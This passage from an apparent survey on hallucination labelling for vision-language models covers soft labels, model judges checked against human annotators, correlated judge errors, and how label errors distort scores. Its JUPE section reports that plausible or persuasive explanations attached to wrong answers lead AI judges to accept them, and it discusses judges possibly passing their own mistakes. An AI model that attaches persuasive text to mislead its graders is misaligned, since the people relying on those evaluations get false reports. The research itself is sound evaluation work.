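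But a soft label doesn't record why people disagreed. A value of 0.33 may mean that the item is ambiguous, or that one careful annotator found a hallucination the other two overlooked. Treating the second case as a mild hallucination preserves the other two annotators' mistake. Three votes also give only a rough estimate of the share of annotators who would mark an item. If a third of all possible annotators would mark "teacher", a panel of three would produce a soft label of 0.33 only 44 percent of the time, and 30 percent of the time nobody on the panel would mark it.

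A firm written criterion gives each label a definite meaning. If the guidelines state that toy animals don't count as animals, a model that calls a teddy bear an animal is marked wrong for a known reason, and the same rule applies to every model. The rule may be arbitrary, and some users would have preferred the opposite, but they can read it and take it into account. Annotators must still apply the rule, however, and SHEEP's annotators often disagreed even though its guidelines were detailed and included worked examples.

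The two approaches suit different kinds of ambiguity. A written rule seems clearly better for category boundaries and hedges, because they recur often and a project can decide them once. A written rule can't determine what is behind the café window, so for such items a soft label or an "unknown" class is more accurate than a forced yes or no. For inferences such as "teacher", examples can reduce the disagreement, but some will remain. In all these cases, a discussion round before the final labels would catch many of the simple oversights that soft labels otherwise mix with real ambiguity.

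For example, researchers can use SHEEP's individual marks to calculate hallucination rates under both majority vote and the any-annotator rule, then check whether the choice of rule changes which of two models has the lower rate.

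## Model judges and how their labels are checked against people

Checking every response by hand is slow, so some projects use a model judge instead. Kogilathota and colleagues had GPT-4 label all 80,000 responses in HALP. Such labels depend on what information the judge is given, and someone still has to measure how often it is wrong.

### What a judge can verify

*Aligning Large Multimodal Models with Factually Augmented RLHF* (Sun, Shen and colleagues, 2023) introduced MMHal-Bench, a benchmark of 96 questions that uses GPT-4 to label whether a model's response contains a hallucination. GPT-4's public interface accepted only text at the time, so the judge is not given the image. For each question, it gets the model's response, the names of the object categories in the image and an answer written by a person.

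A text-only judge can compare a response with its reference, but it can't check the image. Suppose the question about the invented kitchen photograph is "What is next to the kettle?" and the reference answer is "A toaster". If a model replies "A toaster, half hidden behind a bread bin", the judge has to guess whether the photograph shows a bread bin, unless the category list includes one.

Kogilathota and colleagues' judge, GPT-4, also isn't given the image. Its prompt tells it to flag objects that aren't in the image and to pass correct details that go beyond the reference answer. GPT-4 can judge such details only by whether they sound plausible, and hallucinated details often do. Mistaking plausible details for correct ones is less likely on the yes-or-no questions that make up two-thirds of the dataset.

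Other teams ran into this limitation with MMHal-Bench. *RLHF-V* (2023) reports that GPT-4 could not reliably detect hallucinations on the benchmark because the text annotations were incomplete, and uses human labels instead. *Understanding Alignment in Multimodal LLMs* (2024) reports disagreement with about 20 percent of the scores in a review of wins and losses from its own experiments. The review found both missed hallucinations and false alarms, so the paper's evaluation gives GPT-4o the image along with the text.

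Sun and colleagues had reported 94 percent agreement with people. The two figures don't necessarily conflict, because the 20 percent comes from hand-picked cases and from scores that also reflect helpfulness. But the 94 percent is less impressive than it looks, because it covers only two models, and one is the LLaVA model that the questions were written to mislead. A judge that called every LLaVA answer hallucinated would probably have agreed with people most of the time.

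A judge that is given the image can check claims about objects, such as a bread bin, and about colours and positions, but it can also misread the image. In *MLLM-as-a-Judge* (2024), GPT-4V's ratings of response quality had an average correlation of only 0.49 with people's ratings. Newer judges read images more accurately, but researchers also give them harder images. *Seeing Clearly without Training* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) introduces RSHBench, a set of 371 questions about satellite and aerial images, where the answer may depend on a few small ships or a patch of colour. Models fail on these questions because they can't find the relevant part of the image or can't make it out, and a judge given the same image may have the same trouble.

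The RSHBench team tested for this by repeating the labelling with the relevant region cropped and outlined for the judges. The measured hallucination rate of one model, GeoZero, fell only from 49.9 to 48.3 percent. This is mildly reassuring, although the rate can stay stable when individual labels change in opposite directions.

Some judges assess one claim at a time. *Auditing the Reliability of Multimodal Generative Search* (Samieyan Sahneh and Aiello, 2026) used such judges to check 11,943 claims that Gemini 2.5 Pro had made while citing YouTube videos as evidence. Each judge received the claim, enough surrounding text to show what words like "it" referred to, and the video's transcript, title, description and upload date. It then chose one of seven verdicts, including supported, contradicted, overstated and unverifiable.

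Judging each claim separately shows where an error is, and a correct sentence can't distract the judge from a wrong one that follows. But judges can still disagree about what counts as support. According to one video, the nail changes in a genetic syndrome become less frequent from the thumb to the other fingers, whereas Gemini's claim was that they become less severe. One judge labeled the claim overstated, another unverifiable and the third supported.

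These judges are given transcripts, so they label a fact that appears only on screen as unsupported. Samieyan Sahneh and Aiello gave one judge the video for 997 claims, about half of which had been labeled unsupported. The number of supported claims rose by about 125, a quarter of the number previously labeled unsupported.

Finally, several judges can vote. In RSHBench, Gemini-3-pro, GPT-5.2 and Qwen3-max each label every response with access to the image, and the majority decides whether it is hallucinated. As with human annotators, voting removes many errors that the judges make independently, but it doesn't help when all of them lack the necessary evidence.

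### Four checks against people

The next table shows how often judges matched human labels in four projects. The audit's two annotators worked on separate samples, so the table gives two figures per judge for that project.

| Labels | Judge | Human-labelled sample | Agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HALP | GPT-4 | 200 responses | 97% | not reported |
| ClinHallu, image reading | Qwen3.5-27B | a tenth of the benchmark | 91.7% | 0.831 |
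| ClinHallu, knowledge recall | Qwen3.5-27B | same | 89.7% | 0.785 |
| ClinHallu, combining | Qwen3.5-27B | same | 90.3% | 0.805 |
| RSHBench | GPT-5.2 | 100 responses | 95% | 0.893 |
| RSHBench | Qwen3-max | same | 75% | 0.500 |
| RSHBench | Gemini-3-pro | same | 67% | 0.316 |
| Search audit | Gemini 3 Flash | 102 and 101 claims | 90.2%, 95.0% | not reported |
| Search audit | GPT-5.2 | same | 82.4%, 94.1% | not reported |
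| Search audit | Grok 4.1 Fast | same | 80.4%, 90.1% | not reported |

ClinHallu has the most informative comparison because Yang and colleagues also report how well their two evaluators agreed with each other on the same labels. The evaluators' kappas were 0.861, 0.822 and 0.820, only slightly higher than the judge's, so replacing one evaluator with the judge would have made little difference to agreement.

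The averages do hide some clear disagreements. When two evaluators disagree about a yes-or-no label, the judge must side with exactly one of them. So if h is the share of labels on which the evaluators agree, and a is the share of those on which the judge agrees too, then

average judge–human agreement = h × a + (1 − h)/2

For image reading, 0.917 = 0.932a + 0.034, where a is the share of the evaluators' agreed labels that the judge matched. This makes a about 94.7 percent, so the judge contradicted both evaluators on about 5.3 percent of the labels they agreed on. The same calculation gives contradiction rates of 6.6 percent for knowledge recall and 5.7 percent for combining. If the evaluators were right, these contradictions are the judge's clearest errors.

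Even small error rates in the judge's labels matter for the best models. Gemini-3-Flash has an average hallucination rate of 2.3 percent at the combining stage, so a false alarm rate of 2 percent would account for most of it. The human check can't rule out a false alarm rate that high, because about half the labels in its sample were positive at this stage.

For RSHBench, Liu and colleagues checked three model judges against each other and then against people. They first compared each judge with the other two, using only items on which those two agreed. GPT-5.2 matched them 93 percent of the time, Qwen3-max 90 percent and Gemini-3-pro 79 percent. Agreement with people was higher for GPT-5.2, at 95 percent, but lower for Qwen3-max, at 75 percent, and Gemini-3-pro, at 67 percent.

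The team emphasises that the ranking stayed the same, but the levels of agreement changed a lot, and they matter more to anyone who wants to use the labels. With 100 human labels, the 95 percent interval for Qwen3-max's agreement with people runs from about 66 to 82 percent, well below its 90 percent agreement with the other judges. The judge-to-judge comparison excludes items on which the other two judges disagree, which are probably the hardest ones, so it is more likely to overstate a judge's reliability than to be conservative, as the team calls it.

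RSHBench bases its published rates on the majority vote of three judges but does not report how often that vote agrees with people. If the judges' errors were independent, the vote would be wrong on about 10 percent of items, twice as often as GPT-5.2 alone, because the two weaker judges can outvote it.

The choice of judge can also change a paper's conclusion. The same team's mitigation method lowered GeoZero's hallucination rate by about 12 percentage points with GPT-5.2 as the judge and about 13 with Qwen3-max. With Gemini-3-pro, the rate stayed at about 64 percent. Comparison with human labels showed that Gemini-3-pro matched people least often, so its result deserves the least weight.

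### What 97 percent of 200 establishes

GPT-4 matched the experts' consensus on 194 of HALP's 200 checked responses. The standard error of that share is

√(0.97 × 0.03 / 200) = 0.012

Adding and subtracting 1.96 standard errors gives a 95 percent interval of 94.6 to 99.4 percent. The Wilson interval, which is more reliable for shares close to 100 percent, is 93.6 to 98.6 percent. Both are roughly 94 to 99 percent, so if the sample represents the whole dataset, between 1 and 6 percent of the 80,000 labels are wrong, or about 800 to 4,800.

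This interval accounts only for sampling error. It doesn't account for mistakes in the experts' consensus, and it applies to one judge with one prompt on one mix of questions.

Kogilathota and colleagues report overall agreement without saying how many of the six errors were misses and how many were false alarms. The split matters because only about a tenth of the responses in their data contain hallucinations. Each row of the next table assumes 1,000 responses and 30 disagreements between the judge and people, which is 97 percent agreement.

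| True hallucinations | Wrong marks, if all 30 errors are false alarms | Missed hallucinations, if all 30 errors are misses |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 6% of marks | 6% of hallucinations |
| 100 | 23% of marks | 30% of hallucinations |
| 30 | 50% of marks | 100% of hallucinations |

In the last row, a judge that passed everything would score 97 percent.

In an extreme case from HALP, the judge labeled as hallucinated only about 15 (0.87 percent) of Qwen2.5-VL-7B's responses to 1,720 questions about relationships between objects. Even if all 15 labels were wrong, the judge could still agree with people on 99.1 percent of the questions.

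### Samples balanced by the judge's own verdicts

When hallucinations are rare, a random sample contains few of them, so researchers often oversample the items that the judge flagged. In Samieyan Sahneh and Aiello's audit, Gemini 3 Flash flagged about 5 percent of all claims as unsupported, but flagged claims made up about half of each annotator's sample.

In the second annotator's sample, Gemini had flagged 51 claims and passed 50. The annotator agreed with 46 of the flags and all 50 passes, which gives 95 percent agreement and no misses. To estimate agreement on all claims, each group has to count in proportion to its real size. If f is the share of claims that the judge flags, then

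overall agreement = f × (share of flags that are right) + (1 − f) × (share of passes that are right)

With f = 0.05, this is 0.05 × 46/51 + 0.95 × 50/50, or 99.5 percent. Balancing the sample made the judge's overall agreement look lower than it was.

By contrast, the sample understates the miss rate. If the annotator had found one unsupported claim among the 50 that Gemini passed, Gemini would have missed 1 of the 47 hallucinations in the sample, or 2 percent. But Gemini passed 95 percent of all claims, so missed hallucinations would make up 1.9 percent of all claims, compared with the 4.5 percent that Gemini correctly flagged. The estimated miss rate across all claims would then be 30 percent.

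The annotator found no unsupported claims among the 50 that Gemini passed, but with a sample this small, the true share could still be as high as about 6 percent. At that rate, Gemini would miss more unsupported claims than it caught.

The sample is even less informative about GPT-5.2, which flagged between 12.2 and 18.7 percent of claims, depending on the subject. The sample was balanced by Gemini's verdicts, so it contains few of the claims that GPT-5.2 flagged and Gemini passed, and those claims mostly determine whether the audit's headline rate is nearer 4 percent or 19 percent. Measured against the first annotator's labels, GPT-5.2 raised 12 false alarms. Samieyan Sahneh and Aiello plausibly attribute these to its stricter standard for overstatement, but the false alarms still make the higher headline rate harder to trust.

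*CrossHallu* describes a text-only check with a clearer design. It used a probability sample, in which each response had a known chance of selection, of 180 responses from three datasets and six models. The judge agreed with people on 91.1 percent of them, with a 95 percent interval of 86.7 to 95.0. Researchers can add extra flagged items to such a sample if they reweight the results and check enough passed items to find the hallucinations the judge missed.

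People should also label the items before seeing the judge's verdicts. In *What Users Leave Unsaid* (2026), four annotators instead rated how appropriate GPT-5-mini's judgments were. A plausible verdict can influence someone who might have reached a different one alone, so high ratings are weaker evidence of the judge's accuracy than agreement with independent labels.

### Why agreement between judges is weaker evidence

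Model judges that miss the same errors agree on the wrong label, just as human annotators do when they all overlook an error. Two equally accurate judges with unrelated errors would agree less often but be more useful, because most of their errors would show up as disagreements.

Judges also agree with each other more often by chance when they flag few claims. In the search audit, Gemini 3 Flash and Grok 4.1 Fast agreed on more than 96 percent of claims. Two judges that each independently flagged 5 percent of claims at random would agree on 90.5 percent.

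Judges may also agree with other models more than with people. *On Test-Time Scaling for Vision-Language Models* (2026) compared a language model judge with human annotators. Each read a vision-language model's reasoning, without the image, and predicted its final answer. The judge agreed with the vision-language model on 94.3 percent of 250 items and with people on 83.3 percent. Although this task isn't hallucination labelling, it shows that a judge's agreement with another model can overstate its agreement with people.

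Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured shared errors directly on pairs of text responses where the better one was known. GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 each chose correctly 91 to 93 percent of the time, but the average correlation between their errors was 0.56. A standard formula converts the number of judges n and their average error correlation ρ into an equivalent number of independent judges:

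n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

For these three, the result is 3/2.12, or about 1.4. Their errors were not independent even though they came from three different companies. In *SynthAVE* (2026), which concerns product data, 21 judge configurations were equivalent to about 2.6 independent votes. The error correlation was 0.53 between judges from the same model family and 0.34 between judges from different families.

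The formula describes how much averaging reduces random variation, not how accurate a vote will be. When Hossain and colleagues combined six frontier judges with five weaker open-weight ones, the equivalent number rose to 3.8, but the majority vote's accuracy was 91.5 percent, compared with 93.3 percent for the three frontier judges above.

Model judges can be wrong fairly often even when they all agree. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models from seven families judge whether one sentence follows from another, and compared their answers with the majority of 100 people. The models were unanimous on 319 of 1,000 items and wrong on 29 of those, or 9 percent. Independent judges of the same accuracy would almost never have been unanimously wrong. People may also have been divided on some of the 29, since the sample deliberately included many contested items. Sending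 human reviewers only the items on which the models disagreed would have left all 29 uncorrected.

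## Systematic errors of model judges

Model judges repeatedly make some errors on recognisable kinds of items. They may flag true details missing from the reference, accept wrong answers that come with an explanation, give good scores without using the image, or fail to detect their own mistakes.

### True details marked as hallucinations

A judge can apply the wrong labelling criterion without anyone noticing, because the labels look the same. Valjakka and colleagues studied this in text-only question answering, where the judge compares a model's answer with a short reference answer. They compare two labels, each equal to 1 for a hallucinated answer:

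- *Reference faithfulness*: y_faith follows the not-supported rule, with the reference answer R in place of the image (R ⊭ c for at least one claim c).
- *Factual correctness*: y_fact = 1 if, for at least one claim c, either R contradicts c (R ⊨ ¬c), or c is a specific checkable claim (such as a name or date) and is false.

When asked which city the River Yarra flows through, one model answered Melbourne and added that it is the capital of the Australian state of Victoria. The extra detail is true, but the reference is just "Melbourne" and doesn't support it, so y_faith is 1 and y_fact is 0. The two labels agree when an answer is wrong, correct with nothing added, or correct with a false detail added.

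Three small open-weight models each answered 300 questions. One person labelled all 900 answers for factual correctness, looking up details that the reference didn't settle. Seven model judges then labelled them with different prompts. The faithfulness prompt defines a hallucination as any claim that the reference contradicts or doesn't support, and forbids outside knowledge. The factual prompt counts only contradictions and false specific details, and states that a detail's absence from the reference is not a contradiction.

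The table shows the results for Llama-3-8B's 300 answers, of which the annotator marked 134 as hallucinated and 166 as sound. Each cell gives the faithfulness prompt's result first.

| Judge | Kappa with the annotator | False alarms (of 166) | Misses (of 134) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.306 → 0.779 | 110 → 20 | 1 → 13 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.530 → 0.756 | 70 → 15 | 3 → 21 |
| GPT-5-nano | 0.536 → 0.655 | 58 → 23 | 13 → 28 |
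| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.712 → 0.764 | 27 → 17 | 16 → 18 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.567 → 0.591 | 52 → 23 | 14 → 37 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.313 → 0.483 | 96 → 42 | 12 → 35 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.370 → 0.303 | 59 → 13 | 36 → 85 |

With the faithfulness prompt, GPT-5.4 flagged two-thirds of the sound answers. Claude Opus 4.7 flagged far fewer, so the new prompt had less room to improve its results. GPT-5.4 may have followed the instruction to mark unsupported claims more literally than Claude did, so its higher rate doesn't show that it is the worse judge. Valjakka and colleagues do not establish what caused the difference. They have no human labels for reference faithfulness, which would show which judge applied that criterion better.

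The factual prompt is also longer and includes a decision tree, which might have helped by itself. To rule this out, the team gave GPT-5-mini a short and a structured version of each criterion. Over all 900 answers, kappa was 0.41 with the short faithfulness prompt and 0.31 with the structured one, compared with 0.71 and 0.74 for the corresponding factual prompts. Changing the criterion therefore accounts for nearly all of the improvement.

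Every judge in the table missed more hallucinations with the new definition. Llama-3-8B missed 63 percent of them, and its kappa fell. All seven judges had passed six simple test cases for the factual rule, so the smaller ones seem able to follow the rule in simple cases but struggle to apply it to real answers.

To test whether the extra details cause the false alarms, the team took 140 answers that both human annotators had called sound and had GPT-5.6 Sol delete everything except the core answer, without rewording. After a human check, 138 pairs remained, and the deletions had removed about two-thirds of the words. GPT-5-mini, using the faithfulness prompt, flagged 52.9 percent of the full answers and 23.2 percent of the shortened ones. Forty-five answers changed from flagged to passed, and only four changed the other way. The extra details are therefore a major cause of the false alarms,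 but not the only one, since GPT-5-mini still flagged nearly a quarter of the shortened answers.

### From short answers to captions

The same problem should affect captions that a judge compares with short references, possibly more severely. A reference caption names a few things in a picture, while a modern model may describe dozens. A text-only judge prompted to check faithfulness will probably flag most detailed captions, however accurate they are, which would favour models that write little.

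The remedy works less well for image captions, because a text-only judge can recall the capital of Victoria but not what a particular photograph shows. Suppose the reference for the invented kitchen photograph is "A toaster next to a kettle". One caption adds a spoon that is in the photograph, and another adds a knife that isn't. With the faithfulness prompt, a text-only judge marks both additions as errors. With the factual prompt, it has no grounds for marking either, so it no longer wrongly marks the spoon but now misses the knife. Giving the judge the image resolves both cases.

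Model judges' labels also call for more caution when answers are long. With the factual prompt, the three best judges disagreed with the annotator on 4 to 5 percent of answers of up to 32 tokens (words or parts of words), but on 18 to 19 percent of complete answers of at least 96 tokens. People also found the longest answers somewhat harder. Kappa between the two annotators was 0.83 on complete answers and 0.75 on answers cut off at the length limit, while GPT-5-mini's kappa fell from 0.80 to 0.53. Many captions are longer than any of these answers.

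### Wrong answers with plausible explanations

A judge that can see the image should reject an answer that the image contradicts, however the model justifies it. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges*, tested this with the JUPE benchmark, whose main set has 180 questions about medical images, charts and pictures that tend to provoke hallucinations. GPT-5.4 mini answered 84 correctly and 96 incorrectly.

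Fourteen vision-language models then judged each answer. They saw the image, the question and the answer, but no reference, and chose a verdict ranging from "definitely incorrect" to "definitely correct". They also judged the same answers with explanations attached. Some explanations were plain justifications, some were the reasoning GPT-5.4 mini produced with its answer, and others were rewritten using 41 persuasion techniques, such as threats and expert endorsement.

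| Text shown with the answer | Wrong answers rejected | Correct answers rejected |
|---|---|---|
| none | 42.4% | 23.3% |
| plain justification | 29.7% | 12.6% |
| step-by-step reasoning | 28.6% | 11.7% |
| persuasive argument | 29.9% | 12.6% |
| generic filler | 45.5% | 25.1% |
| reasoning about a different question | 74.5% | 54.0% |

Counting rejections as hallucination labels, adding plain justifications to the answers raised the judges' miss rate by 12.7 percentage points and lowered their false alarm rate by 10.7. These changes nearly cancel in overall accuracy, which fell by less than 2 points from 58.3 percent, so a team that checked only accuracy would hardly notice them. The judges rejected about 33 percent of the bare answers but only 22 percent of the same answers with a plain justification. A model that justifies its answers would therefore appear to hallucinate less than one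 that gives identical answers without justification.

Cai and colleagues used signal detection theory to separate two possible causes: the judges may have become worse at telling wrong answers from correct ones, or they may have become more willing to accept any answer. The theory assumes that each answer gives the judge some impression of how likely it is to be correct. These impressions form one bell curve for correct answers and another of the same width for wrong ones, and the judge rejects everything below a threshold. Two numbers describe the judge:

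- *Discriminability*: d′ = z(wrong answers rejected) − z(correct answers rejected). This is the distance between the two curves.
- *Criterion*: c = ½ [z(wrong answers rejected) + z(correct answers rejected)]. This is the position of the threshold, and a lower value means more acceptance.

The function z converts a share into a number of standard deviations from the middle of a normal curve, so z(0.5) = 0. Without an explanation, the average rates give z(0.424) = −0.19 and z(0.233) = −0.73, so d′ = 0.54 and c = −0.46. With plain justifications, d′ is 0.61 and c is −0.84, which means the curves are about as far apart but the threshold has moved well towards acceptance.

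Averaged across judges, the criterion fell by 0.39 and discriminability rose by 0.04. The fall in the criterion is clearly more than chance. The evidence on discriminability is weaker, because the 95 percent interval for its change runs from −0.16 to +0.26, which is consistent with a sizeable loss or gain from the starting value of about 0.54.

The last two rows of the table are controls. Generic filler, which looks like an explanation but has no content specific to the question, moved the criterion slightly towards rejection. Extra text alone therefore doesn't make judges lenient. Reasoning about a different question moved all 14 judges towards rejection, so they do respond to the content of the text. This second control is not neutral, however, because an explanation that doesn't fit the question is a reason to distrust the answer.

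Even after a judge had called a wrong answer "definitely incorrect", a plausible explanation led it to accept the answer 36 to 39 percent of the time, compared with 10 percent for generic filler. Deliberate persuasion had no additional effect on average, and the techniques with the most persuasive language worked no better than those with the least.

Two judges were exceptions. Gemini 3.1 Pro rejected more wrong answers with plain justifications than without them (67.7 percent, up from 61.5). Its threshold moved towards rejection by about the same small amount for plausible explanations as for generic filler, so the content of the explanation seems to have mattered little. GPT-5.6 Luna also rejected more wrong answers (38.5 percent, up from 28.1), but in its case discriminability improved, even with generic filler. It is unclear why meaningless text would help. But on a second set of questions,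 about objects in everyday photographs, Luna's rejection of wrong answers fell from 75.0 to 70.8 percent.

The main questions were hard for the judges, which answered only 52 percent correctly on average and might reasonably have given weight to an explanation when unsure. Persuasive explanations also swayed them on 70 easy questions, 93 percent of which they could answer correctly themselves. GPT-5.4 mini had written deliberately wrong answers to these questions, and persuasive explanations lowered the judges' rejection of those answers from 84 to 77 percent, a smaller drop than on the hard questions.

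### Attempts to make judges less credulous

JUPE tests the effect of adding one sentence to the judge's prompt. The next table shows averages over ten judges. Every row except the first uses persuasive explanations.

| Instruction added | Wrong answers rejected | Correct answers rejected |
|---|---|---|
| none, and no explanation shown | 40.2% | 22.5% |
| none | 24.4% | 11.3% |
| be conservative about accepting the answer | 30.4% | 14.3% |
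| work out your own answer first | 27.5% | 13.3% |
| the explanation may bias you | 25.3% | 11.7% |
| the explanation may be persuasive | 25.2% | 11.2% |
| summarise the explanation first | 24.2% | 11.8% |

The warnings had almost no effect. Asking for caution recovered 6 of the 16 points lost but raised false alarms by 3 points. By the formula above, d′ rose only from 0.52 to 0.55, so the instruction mostly moved the threshold back. The effect varied between judges. Gemma 3-12B rejected 22.7 points more of the wrong answers, while InternVL3.5-8B rejected 1 point fewer.

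Letting six open-weight judges reason before their verdict didn't solve the problem either, as explanations still raised their ratings of wrong answers. Reasoning even raised their ratings of wrong answers that came without an explanation, from 0.56 to 0.62 on a scale from 0 to 1. Stronger models might benefit more from reasoning, but the commercial judges in the main experiment ran with it at the lowest level their developers allow.

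Hiding the explanation from the judge is the simplest defence, but it brings back the higher false alarm rate in the first row and works only when the answer can stand alone. In a caption, the persuasive detail is part of the text being judged, so it can't be hidden, and it may inflate ratings even more. When Cai and colleagues combined the answer and explanation in one response, the explanation raised the ratings of wrong answers by 0.20 to 0.23, compared with about 0.14 when the two were separate.

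### Scores given without the image or the question

If a judge really compares a response with an image, its score should fall when someone takes the image away. Lee, Park and Im (2026), in *MM-JudgeBias*, turned this idea into a test of 26 judges with 1,804 samples from 29 existing benchmarks. Each judge scores a response from 1 to 10, then scores it again after a change to its input. If y is the first score and ŷ the second, two measures summarise the results:

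- *Bias-Deviation*, for changes that should lower the score: the average of max(y − ŷ, 0) / (y − 1).
- *Bias-Conformity*, for changes that shouldn't matter: the average of 1 − |y − ŷ| / max(y − 1, 10 − y).

If a judge gives a score of 9 with the photograph and 7 with a black image, it has deducted 2 of a possible 8 points, so its Bias-Deviation is 0.25. The ideal value for both measures is 1. The table shows four of the judges, the first three with reasoning switched on.

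| Change | Score should | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 | GPT-5.1 | Qwen2.5-VL-72B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| black image instead of the original | fall | 0.91 | 0.68 | 0.19 | 0.08 |
| question removed | fall | 0.28 | 0.59 | 0.21 | 0.16 |
| both of these | fall | 0.99 | 0.92 | 0.20 | 0.22 |
| unrelated question | fall | 0.98 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| unrelated image | fall | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.30 | 0.21 |
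| detailed caption added to the question | stay | 0.94 | 0.92 | 0.91 | 0.82 |
| unrelated image added to a text-only task | stay | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.96 | 0.90 |
| image altered without changing its meaning | stay | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.87 | 0.86 |
| question or keywords written on the image | stay | 0.93 | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.85 |

The row for an unrelated image matters most for hallucination labels, because a description of one photograph is mostly unsupported by another. GPT-5.1 took off only 30 percent of the available points when the image was unrelated. The average doesn't show whether it lowered every score a little, or detected the mismatch in about a third of the samples and missed it in the rest. All four judges detected an unrelated question almost every time, but doing so requires only a comparison of two texts.

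Removing the question is a less convincing test, because a judge that keeps its score high may be rewarding a response that still describes the image accurately. The average of the nine measures also overstates how well inattentive judges perform. A judge that gave every input the same score would get 0 on the first five measures and 1 on the last four, for an average of 0.44. Qwen2.5-VL-72B averages 0.57, and Gemini 3 Pro averages 0.87.

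Reasoning helped in some respects. Six of the models have versions with and without reasoning. The reasoning version reacted more strongly to a black image in five of the six, but to an unrelated image in only two. These judges all date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may do better.

JUPE includes a similar test with some newer judges, and it shows how explanations and image neglect combine. With a blank image and no explanation, 11 judges rejected 60 percent of the wrong answers and 54 percent of the correct ones, which is mostly sensible because they had nothing to check the answers against. When they also read a plain justification, they rejected only 37 percent of the wrong answers and 30 percent of the correct ones, so they accepted most answers based on text about an image they couldn't see.

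Any project can run this kind of check on its own judge by swapping the images between items and repeating the labelling. If most of the descriptions that passed the first time still pass, the judge isn't basing its labels on the images.

### Judges that assess their own answers

SHEEP's model judge was Gemma 3, which was also one of the five models whose answers the dataset contains. Measured against human labels, it had high rates of both false alarms and misses. It also assigned a lower hallucination rate to its own answers than to those of other models, either because it was lenient or because its answers may have been better. Telling these apart requires comparing the judge's rates with human rates for the same answers, to see whether the gap is unusually large for Gemma 3's own answers.

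Valjakka and colleagues report figures for such a comparison with an older model, Gemma-2-9B. The next table shows the share of answers each labeller marked as hallucinated. The judges were given the factual prompt.

| Answers written by | Human annotator | Gemma-2-9B as judge | Qwen2.5-7B as judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 38.0% | 29.7% | 32.7% |
| Llama-3-8B | 44.7% | 40.0% | 47.0% |
| Mistral-7B | 51.0% | 35.7% | 45.0% |

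Gemma-2-9B was lenient in general, with no sign of special leniency towards its own answers. The hallucination rate it reported was below the annotator's by 8 points for its own answers, 5 for Llama's and 15 for Mistral's. It gave its own answers the lowest rate, but the annotator and Qwen2.5-7B, which had written none of the answers, also gave Gemma's answers the lowest rate. Llama-3-8B's results are similar: it missed 63 percent of the hallucinations in its own answers, compared with 51 percent in Gemma's and 76 percent in Mistral's.

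JUPE's results suggest the opposite for questions about images. In another test, Gemini 3 Flash answered the questions instead of GPT-5.4 mini, and eight models judged a sample of its answers. Comparing these answers with GPT-5.4 mini's, both without explanations, shows how each judge judges its own mistakes.

| Judge | GPT-5.4 mini's wrong answers rejected | Gemini 3 Flash's wrong answers rejected |
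|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 mini | 17.7% | 28.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 35.4% | 40.0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 40.6% | 31.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 61.5% | 42.0% |
| four open-weight judges, average | 46.7% | 49.0% |

The two sets were about equally hard for the open-weight judges. But GPT-5.4 mini and Gemini 3 Flash each rejected their own wrong answers about 10 percentage points less often than the other's, and the larger model from each company showed a gap in the same direction. The first set has 96 wrong answers and the second only 50, so gaps of 5 or 10 points could be due to chance, though their consistent direction makes this less likely.

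If the pattern is real, it may come from repeated misreading rather than favouritism. A model that misread an image when it answered will often misread it again when it judges, and so accept its own answer. The easy questions in JUPE help to separate the two explanations, because GPT-5.4 mini wrote their wrong answers on purpose and could answer nearly all the questions correctly. As a judge, it rejected 80 percent of its planted mistakes, close to the average of 84 percent for all judges. Authorship therefore seems to matter little when the judge can read the image correctly. The test isn't decisive, because a deliberate mistake may differ from one the model would make naturally. A judge from another developer is the safer choice under either explanation.

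### Why a majority vote helps little

Suppose three judges are each wrong on 10 percent of items, and a majority vote decides the label. If their errors are independent, the vote is wrong with probability

3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 0.028

or 2.8 percent. Now suppose that 6 percent of the items mislead all three judges, perhaps because the wrong answers come with good explanations. On the remaining 94 percent, each judge errs independently 4.3 percent of the time, so that its total error rate is still 10 percent. The vote is then wrong with probability

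0.06 + 0.94 × (3 × 0.043² × 0.957 + 0.043³) = 0.065

or 6.5 percent. Adding more judges of the same kind could never bring this below 6 percent. The correlation between two judges' errors in this example is 0.57, almost the same as the 0.56 that Hossain and colleagues measured for three frontier models.

A majority vote among judges may not help when the prompt itself causes the error. With the faithfulness prompt, GPT-5.4 flagged 144 of Mistral-7B's 147 sound answers and GPT-5-mini flagged 117, so both models flagged at least 114 of the same answers (144 + 117 − 147). On a panel of three, they would outvote even a perfect third judge on those answers, and the panel would wrongly flag at least 114 of the 147, or about 78 percent. With the factual prompt, GPT-5.4 wrongly flagged 40 of the 147 and GPT-5-mini flagged 32.

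## How label errors limit a measured score

A hallucination detector is scored on whether its output matches the label, so when the label is wrong, a correct output counts as an error and an incorrect one counts as a success. Su (2024), in *On Truthing Issues in Supervised Classification*, compares this to grading a quiz with an answer key that contains errors, and finds that researchers have studied evaluating with wrong labels much less than training on them.

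### Accuracy

Let A be a detector's true accuracy and e the share of labels that are wrong. Suppose the two kinds of error are independent, so that the detector is right equally often on correctly and wrongly labelled items. With only two possible answers, it matches the label when both are right or both are wrong:

measured accuracy = A(1 − e) + (1 − A)e

If A is 0.95 and e is 0.10, this gives a score of 0.855 + 0.005 = 0.86. A detector with a true accuracy of 0.90 would score 0.82, so the 5-point gap between the two detectors shrinks to 4 points. A perfect detector would score 0.90, or 1 − e in general. Label errors multiply every gap between detectors by 1 − 2e and move every score towards 0.5, but the better detector still scores higher.

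That ordering is reliable only if the label error rate is the same for hallucinated and supported items. Suppose half the items are hallucinated, and the labels wrongly mark 20 percent of the supported items as hallucinated but miss no hallucinations. Detector X catches 80 percent of hallucinations and passes 95 percent of supported items, for a true accuracy of 87.5 percent. Detector Y catches 95 percent and passes 78 percent, for a true accuracy of 86.5 percent. Measured against these labels, X scores 78.5 percent and Y scores 80.9 percent. Y flags more supported items, and a fifth of those are mislabeled as hallucinated, so flagging them counts as correct.

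### AUROC

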